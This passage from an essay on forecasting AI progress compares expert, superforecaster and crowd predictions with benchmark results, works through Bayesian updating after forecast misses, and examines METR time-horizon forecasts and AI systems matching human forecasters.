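| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range that forecasters had been 90% sure of. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected AI to pass 50% on MATH by 2025, but it did so in 2022. The prizes were small, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

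The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts were due. Had they been due a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following year, but when progress comes in jumps, the accuracy of a forecast for a single date can depend on luck.

Forecasters did better in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts with the scores AI reached, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those on Metaculus were close to both results. The tournament's AI experts were the next most accurate, followed by its superforecasters and then Hypermind, whose median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was again far too low. By Steinhardt's estimate, combining the strengths of two models that existed when that forecast was made would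 have given 74.2%.

That ranking is partly provisional, because the tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against what Metaculus expected in 2023. But the superforecasters' first answers on MATH were clearly wrong. In summer 2022 they were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%, just as a new Google model raised the record from 7% to 50%.

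### Why researchers missed things that had already happened

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers about 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Scott Alexander checked the answers from 2016 and 2022 in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023). The 352 researchers in the first survey looked unbiased, since AI reached six milestones earlier than their median date and six later. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did.

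The 2022 survey asked the same questions, and by June 2023 nine milestones had come earlier than researchers expected. None could have come late by then, because the earliest date researchers gave for any milestone was 2024. But they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. Some of the nine had already been met before the survey. For example, an AI beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

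Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Someone who feels that a problem is hard but solvable might say "six years" whenever asked, which means 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, although the same reasoning produced both. The median shift between the two surveys was three years. Without new evidence, it would have been zero if researchers always thought in dates and six years if they always thought in waiting times.

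This explains why the second survey's forecasts were poor, and it makes the first survey's accuracy less impressive. Researchers in 2022 were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would master first. They expected the first to be the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't mastered a year later. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a person by 2027, five years later than the 2016 group had predicted.

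The researchers did change their forecast for mathematics. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. Even 2037 may be far too late. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster thought the prediction had failed, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

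Experts have kept underestimating AI progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

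### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A group that expected very fast progress made much more accurate forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people did. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

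| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
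| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from the reasons people gave that some had noted how hard Cybench was but hadn't extended the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

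Forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing until they approached 90%. Epoch AI was puzzled that this didn't happen and doubted that faulty questions were to blame. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the expected answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming. Forecasters may have predicted the models' abilities correctly but missed the scores because of the faulty tests.

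Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that rating rose too. Many had thought models would be unable to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if models meaningfully helped people with basic training.

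People who expected HLMI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than everyone else, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So one good year of benchmark forecasts can't show whose date for HLMI is better.

### Self-driving cars and *AI 2027*

Self-driving cars are a clear modern case of people expecting too much. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars with an employee on board. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

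Demonstrations made self-driving look closer to solved than it was. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. It will complete 99.9% of ten-mile demonstrations without one, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day will make 100 of them daily. Nobody could run such a service. To cut the rate a thousandfold, engineers must deal with rare situations that demonstrations hardly ever include. Musk was also selling cars, so the dates he predicted may have been partly advertising.

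*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of AI progress, though by much less. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in early 2026 and found that, on the quantities they could measure, AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. This counts against Kokotajlo more than Lifland, who had expected slower progress from the start. He told AXRP that the group had made the story as plausible as it could for something so detailed, knowing that every added detail makes a scenario less likely.

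Coding uplift, the measure of how much AI speeds up programmers, got one of the lowest scores, mostly because the forecasters later decided that they had set its early 2025 value too high. When the AI Futures Project published the scenario, METR had not yet released a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The forecasters thought uplift had grown during 2025, but only to about where they had originally believed it started. AI companies' revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, according to a commenter who appears to be one of the graders, in a reply published by Second Thoughts.

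### Do forecasters underrate abilities and overrate effects?

These errors suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change. The results of a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 fit this pattern. On the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, but the error was small enough to be due to chance. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Musk's about robotaxis also fit the pattern, as does the AI Digest readers' forecast of public concern, which was about three times too high.

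The evidence on abilities is a little one-sided, because the best score on a benchmark never falls, so a forecast of little change can only err by being too low. Some forecasts of abilities were still too high. Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to cope better with altered pictures than it did, and the researchers of 2016 expected robots to fold laundry too soon. Simon and Good, writing long before anyone could observe the effects of such machines, overestimated what machines would be able to do. By contrast, Cotra's biological anchors underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

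The revenue result contradicts the second half of the pattern. Revenue is a practical effect of AI, yet a group with unusually high expectations of AI predicted only about half of the actual figure. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third of the 421, expected about $17 billion, which was little better than the median forecast.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct figure and remove about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year. Some forecasters may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning clearly did.

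The clearest overestimates, however, were about whether AI would replace workers, which revenue doesn't measure. People can buy more AI without employing fewer workers. At the Mayo Clinic, the use of AI and the number of radiologists rose together. A forecast based on Hinton's talk would have been roughly right about the clinic's use of AI but badly wrong about its staffing. A hospital can start using a program as soon as it helps with one task, but it can dismiss a radiologist only when something else does the whole job and the law allows it.

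This narrower pattern fits the cases better, but it is based on only two professions and one year of revenue forecasts. If it holds, replacement will come later than forecast only while AI lacks some necessary part of a job. AI can gain the missing part, as it has in driving, where Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

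## How far a past error should move a forecast

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. Someone surprised in this way may want to move their date for transformative AI earlier. How much earlier depends on how much more likely the surprise was if AI will soon transform society than if it won't.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far an error should move a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. An AI then gets a benchmark score that had a 30% chance of happening by now if progress is fast, but only a 2% chance if it is slow. Beforehand, the chance of both fast progress and this score was 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, and the chance of both slow progress and this score was 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016. Since the score did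 happen, the probability of fast progress is now 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.016), or about 79%.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The forecaster started at odds of 1 to 4 for fast progress, and the score was 15 times as likely under fast progress as under slow, so the odds become 15 to 4.

Suppose also that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. Before the surprise, the forecast was 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15%, or 24%. The single benchmark score raises it to 0.79 × 60% + 0.21 × 15%, or about 50%, roughly double the earlier figure.

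But this calculation assumes that if AI improves quickly on benchmarks, it also changes the world quickly. Suppose the forecaster splits "fast" into two equally likely possibilities.

| Possibility | Before the surprise | After it | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast everywhere | 10% | 39.5% | 60% |
| Fast on benchmarks, slow in use | 10% | 39.5% | 15% |
| Slow | 80% | 21% | 15% |

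The same surprise now raises the forecast only from about 20% to 33%. The score was equally likely under both kinds of fast progress, so it can't help the forecaster tell them apart. Even a forecaster who became certain that benchmark progress was fast would reach only 37.5%.

The second calculation is the important one because most of the recorded surprises are benchmark scores, and there are good reasons to think scores could rise faster than usefulness. Companies improve models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a further obstacle in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Self-driving cars and booking agents have to fail in real conditions before developers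 can fix them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Naam argues that AI companies' own data already show a wide gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work.

The equal split is a guess too. A forecaster who thinks that four fifths of the "fast" probability belongs to "fast everywhere" would raise the forecast from 22% to 43%. Forecasters need evidence from workplaces to tell the two possibilities apart. Suppose companies start accepting complete projects from AI, and this had a 40% chance of happening by now if progress is fast everywhere and a 10% chance otherwise. The forecast of 33% would then rise to about 48%.

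### Misses that share a cause

If a second surprising score were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 15 again and raise the probability of fast progress from 79% to 98%. But a model that does unexpectedly well on one exam will probably do well on a similar one. If the second score, given the first, is 90% likely under fast progress and 60% likely under slow progress, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 85%.

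In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave four AI achievements that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together, as if the achievements were independent, gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, so the experts' forecasts would look 65 times better. But all four achievements came from the same progress in language models. If the four were a single surprise, the experts' forecasts were only about 2.5 times better.

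It is also possible to group too many misses together. Everyone in the tournament made their forecasts in 2022, so they couldn't learn from one miss before making the next. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had seen several years of such misses by late 2025, but still predicted too low a score on a programming benchmark. Their miss is partly new evidence, because it suggests that forecasters hadn't corrected enough for the earlier ones.

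### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Forecasters who expect to keep moving their forecast in one direction should move it now. If someone says 24% today but expects to say about 40% next year, they already believe something closer to 40%.

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the first invented example, the surprising score had a 7.6% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast rises from 24% to 50.5%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls slightly, to 21.8%. The weighted average is 24%. The forecaster will probably revise downwards, but starting at 24% isn't a mistake, because the rise, though unlikely, would be much larger than the fall.

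A surprise that doesn't happen is therefore evidence too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes reasons he had seen to expect very fast progress that year. With progress that fast, the time horizon METR measures might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was well short of that, so he reconsidered his timeline.

Groups of experts seem to break the rule. *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had been too pessimistic about simple programming, and predicts that their answers in the next survey will be "shorter again". The median date for HLMI was indeed five years earlier in the next AI Impacts survey. Each survey reaches a different mix of researchers, so the median could have moved this way even if every researcher followed the rule. But anyone who can predict which way the median will move should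 already be using a different date from the latest survey's.

In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, and wrote that she had changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking to people. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found it suspicious that she moved in the same direction as opinion around her, without any clear event to explain it. People can have good reasons to change a forecast without any news, such as finding a mistake in their own reasoning. But a forecaster who already suspects that more thought will lead to an earlier date has a reason to choose an earlier date immediately.

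The rule applies to the probability that an event happens by a fixed year, and it can mislead people who apply it to median dates. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The median is then always about 13.5 years away, so each year without AGI moves it a year later. The forecaster can predict this shift and doesn't need to correct for it.

A large revision doesn't prove an earlier mistake either, since the forecaster in the first example was right to go from 24% to 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz argues otherwise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), saying that people who changed their forecasts a lot after METR's report on Anthropic must have been wrong before. His argument is stronger where the evidence was already public. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus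 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5-fold. Infobae adds that the documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put it at 1.7-fold, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. People who believed Anthropic's figures had little to learn from METR's, but those who distrusted them because the company was about to sell shares to the public had a good reason to wait for outsiders to check.

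### Moving a forecast or widening it

After an error, a forecaster can move the forecast, widen its range, or do both. Suppose two people have each made five forecasts of how long something would take. For the first person, everything took about half as long as forecast. For the second, the five things took 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as long as forecast. Both now forecast that a new AI milestone is ten years away. The first should change this to five years and can keep the range fairly narrow. The second has no reason to change the ten years, but should allow for anything from two and a half years to forty.

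Widening a forecast can matter to planners even when the median stays the same. Suppose a forecast for AGI follows a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8 years. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation, the chance of AGI by 2032 rises from about 5% to about 21%, and the chance that AGI comes after 2058 rises by the same amount. A government that had ignored a 5% risk might prepare for a 21% one.

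Cotra's biological anchors forecast needed both an earlier date and a wider range, because her figure for progress in algorithms was too low and the model left out her doubts about it. I. J. Good's forecast was too early, and he was similarly overconfident. Muehlhauser quotes Good's 1959 estimate that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989.

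Widening a forecast's range also makes it less useful. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said that the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take between five and 500 years. Almost nothing could prove him wrong, but nobody could plan around a range that wide.

One error often requires no correction. A calibrated forecaster should expect events given a 10% chance to happen occasionally. If five out of ten such events happen, the forecasts probably need correcting, unless the five share a cause.

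### Finding the cause first

The right correction depends on what went wrong, and the first explanation that fits may be false. In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her predictions for the previous year. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion had been little more than half the actual figure. At first she blamed a misreading. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, but she had taken it to mean the whole year's total, which was indeed close to $17 billion. She then realised that she must have got her figure by multiplying the starting value in the survey, which was already annualised, so the misreading had not caused the error and the match was a coincidence.

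If the misreading had caused the error, she could have read the next question more carefully and kept her estimate of growth. Since the misreading didn't cause it, the likely causes were the survey's starting value, which was too low, and her underestimate of growth. Only her underestimate is a reason to expect faster growth in future.

On benchmarks, Cotra had been somewhat too optimistic about almost everything except FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. If she had simply corrected for last year's bias, she would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026, but her main one turned out to be too low even without that correction.

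Sometimes a forecast is wrong because of how progress is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale like Celsius, where each extra unit always means the same amount of change. Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who was surprised by how quickly models made the first step would be mistaken to expect the second to be just as fast, since the surprise came mostly from how METR's scale works.

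Forecasters can't always find the cause of an error. The AI Futures Project, for example, couldn't firmly establish why its model had failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic. In such cases, widening the forecast is safer than moving it by an exact amount. Forecasters can also easily invent an explanation afterwards, so they should check whether the proposed correction would have improved other past forecasts, including ones they didn't use to devise it.

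### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. In March, after finding a bug, it corrected this to about 12 hours, half of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year.

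In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra worked out what she should have predicted. If the horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every *d* days, it is 5 × 2^(365/*d*) hours after a year. The result depends on which past period is used to estimate *d*. She also noticed that she should have counted from 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, instead of from January, so the last column uses the November date.

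| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon after one year | Horizon at end of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019–2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days | from 2024 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 68 hours |

In January Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year instead of doing this arithmetic. That gave 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. This was a defensible compromise, since someone who couldn't choose between the 212-day and 118-day trends might have settled on about 26 hours, the geometric mean of 16 and 43. But she wrote that she had taken the faster trend quite seriously, so her median should have been higher and her 80th percentile higher still. She concluded that she would probably have done better by forecasting the next year from only the previous year instead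 of the previous seven.

The choice of period doesn't explain the whole miss. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Even at one doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon would have reached only about 9 hours by then. The rest could be a real acceleration or measurement error, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide. Cotra put more trust in the results on individual tasks. The test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts and four of them every time.

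Even on the slowest of the three trends, a time horizon of 12 hours in February passes 24 hours by September. On the fastest, it reaches about 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

Cotra had another reason to guess high. Large software projects usually split into smaller pieces that different people can do in parallel. If some AI systems can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and others can divide up the work and keep records, together they might make progress on projects of almost any length. The horizon would then grow faster than any steady doubling. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

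Cotra's forecasts about AI replacing researchers moved much less. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6's result she again thought 10% was about right, even though that result had more than quadrupled her time horizon forecast. This fits the invented example with two kinds of fast progress, because AI could do very long software tasks and still lack the judgement that research requires.

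Using only the latest year is also risky, because a single year contains few models, so one unusual release can distort the trend, and a recent burst of progress may have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer raise its share as quickly. If this is right, a forecaster who followed Cotra's new rule would do well until the slowdown and then overshoot.

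Her rule would at least have helped the year before. As of August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2024 rate was therefore a better guide to 2025 than the long-run average, though it was still too slow.

### Do people who were right earlier deserve more weight?

Some people expected fast progress years before most experts did. It seems natural to trust them more now, and Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, is an established way to do this. An analyst first asks experts test questions whose answers only the analyst knows, and the experts answer with ranges. Those whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim, without being needlessly wide, get more weight on the real question. Experts who do badly may get none.

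Even a short test can expose serious overconfidence. If an expert gives ten ranges and claims to be 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the right answer. A calibrated expert would get five or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, but would get eight or fewer right about 26% of the time, so ten questions can't separate good forecasters from very good ones.

The method also assumes that the test questions require the same skill as the real one. For long-range forecasts about AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best check of this so far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

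Some of the long-run estimates may still be better than others. Many of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill to compare. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. For short-run forecasts, combining people's answers therefore improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group.

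Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, says such debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

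A more promising approach is to score people on the questions where their views of the future lead to different predictions. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most.

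One such question from the original tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds that the experts' view is the better one should rise ninefold. If he doesn't, the odds should move towards the superforecasters by only about 9%, because both groups thought it very likely that he wouldn't. A few years without such a statement would therefore be weak evidence against the people who expected AGI early.

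Luck can produce impressive records when many people make forecasts. If 400 people guess at random on five questions with even odds, about 12 of them will get all five right. Anyone who looks for experts after the results are in will find those 12 and may think they have special insight.

People add to the problem by remembering whichever forecast suits the moment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying in November that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". If it does, many people will say that he predicted it in *AI 2027*, even though in December 2025 his median for an automated coder alone was late 2029. A fair record would include every forecast he published and its date. It would also include his reasons, since a person can be right by accident. For instance,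 Yudkowsky correctly argued that Cotra's 2050 was too late, but he also expected a new approach to AI that hasn't appeared.

So a good record deserves some extra weight, mainly on questions like the ones that produced it. Suppose someone had trusted two groups equally, one that gave transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance and one that gave it 15%, for an average of 37.5%. The first group's benchmark forecasts then proved 2.5 times better, the same advantage the experts had on the tournament's AI questions. If benchmarks were a fair test of the whole disagreement, weighting the groups accordingly would raise the average to 47%. If benchmarks were only a partial test, the average should rise less.

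### Correcting too much

A forecaster who has just been wrong can also overreact. Suppose she forecasts a benchmark score 20 points too low. Chance usually puts her forecasts out by about 15 points, and she thinks she may also have a constant bias, probably around 10 points in either direction. If these are the standard deviations of two bell curves, her best estimate of the bias is 20 × 10² ÷ (10² + 15²), or about 6 points. She should raise her next forecast by that amount, because raising it by the full 20 would probably overshoot.

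Four independent misses averaging 20 points would justify a correction of about 13 points, because averaging tends to cancel out chance errors but not a constant bias. If the four misses had a single cause and were perfectly correlated, the correction would still be only 6 points.

A whole field can also overreact. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few AI experts discussed human-level AI as possible within decades, partly because earlier optimism had failed so badly. They were right that it wasn't close, but he found no survey of experts on the subject between 1972 and 2005, so the field lost about three decades of forecasts it could have learned from.

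The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic could be an overcorrection in the other direction. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster could kill very large numbers of people within six months. Even most people who worry about such risks thought a disaster was more likely to be years away than months. Anthropic had removed the most important evidence from the report, and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Infobae reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

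Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He recommends plans that would work whether or not it arrives that soon. This is sensible for anyone whose forecast has just moved a long way, since the forecast could easily move back.

Other people respond to a failed forecast by dismissing forecasting altogether. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how critics of the biological anchors model reasoned that it might be wrong, so the future was uncertain, so they could go on believing everything would be fine. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. The model was wrong, but its date now looks too late, so the people who took comfort from its flaws were mistaken about the direction of the error.

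Suppose a model gives transformative AI by 2040 a 50% chance, and a sceptic would have said 20% without seeing the model. Then the model makes a bad mistake on some other question. If the sceptic now gives the model's forecast and their own equal weight, they get 35%, and if they ignore the model, they are back at 20%. To say 5%, they would need separate evidence that transformative AI is unlikely, and the model's mistake doesn't provide any.

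## What AI forecasters can contribute to forecasting AI

Some AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. Several people and organisations had predicted when this would happen, so their predictions can now be checked, which isn't yet possible for predictions of when transformative AI will arrive. These systems might help to forecast that date, but a good record on elections and share prices doesn't guarantee that they can.

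### When AI would match superforecasters

In 2024 Nate Silver said that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said two or three. They returned to the question in July 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)*. Silver thought his estimate was still about right. He argued that politics and poker keep changing, unlike a mathematics problem, which stays the same while a model works on it. He added that language models were very bad at poker. Cowen now said one or two years. He saw superforecasters as disciplined people with good methods, and guessed that GPT-5 could match them if given a five-page prompt written by five of them.

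In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger fitted a straight line to the scores of successive models on ForecastBench (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). The best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, the superforecasters had 0.081, and the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The line reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026. Metaculus (2026) extrapolated scores on its own test in the same way and got June 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

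| Forecast | Made | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2024, repeated July 2025 | 2034 at the earliest |
| Cowen | July 2025 | mid-2026 to mid-2027 |
| ForecastBench trend | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Panel's superforecasters | published February 2026 | 2028 |
| Panel's experts | published February 2026 | 2030 |
| Panel's members of the public | published February 2026 | 2033 |
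| Metaculus trend | May 2026 | June 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity between AI and human forecasters in July 2026, and Metaculus's bots and professionals were almost level that summer. The ForecastBench trend had therefore predicted parity about four months too late, while Cowen's range began in July. That month, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, and a bot won it in September.

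The panel's error may be smaller than it looks, because its members predicted when AI would beat the human score, and in July the best system's score was only statistically indistinguishable from it. Good Judgment says that many panellists who gave early dates also thought beating the human score would mean little. Some shared Good Judgment's objections to the benchmark, and one said that, with enough entries, a system would eventually pass by luck.

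Metaculus's trend gave too late a date partly because it tracked models with one standard prompt. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026, which is close to what happened. But extrapolation can also give dates that are too early. In February, Metaculus projected that AI could pass its users' combined forecast by April, but in May the standard models were still slightly behind.

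The ForecastBench trend came closest of the calculated forecasts, but Cowen did about as well without a calculation, and one case can't show which method is better. The date of this milestone was also unusually easy to forecast. The forecasters knew the level AI had to reach, and the remaining gap was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the trend had to last only about another year. For transformative AI, nobody knows the required level, and the trend may have to last a decade. The ForecastBench line can't continue that long, because about five years after parity it would reach a Brier score of zero, which means perfect foresight.

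### Whether forecasting skill implies research judgement

AI's success at forecasting is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner only if it makes faster progress elsewhere more likely, above all in AI research. People who already expected parity in 2026 learn little from it. Anyone who agreed with Silver should reconsider, but how much depends on whether AI research requires the same skill as forecasting.

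A laboratory with a hundred ideas and enough computing power to test five has to predict which will work. If de Neufville is right that AI can replace some of a forecaster's judgement with fuller analysis, it may also be able to replace some of a researcher's.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this skill directly in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. Half the changes were meant to raise a program's score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and a description of each change.

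Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.38, and the weakest model's was 0.13. Under a simple statistical model, a laboratory that ran only the idea Opus ranked highest would improve on an average idea by 70% (√0.49) as much as if it had run the best idea. That would save a lot of computing power, but small changes to an existing program are much easier to judge than a new research direction.

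Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus had typically predicted about 1.2. But the largest results are partly due to luck, which no forecaster could have predicted. Changes that Opus expected to move the score by one standard deviation moved it by about 0.8 on average (0.49 ÷ 0.61, the slope of the fitted line), so by this measure Opus slightly overestimated the effects.

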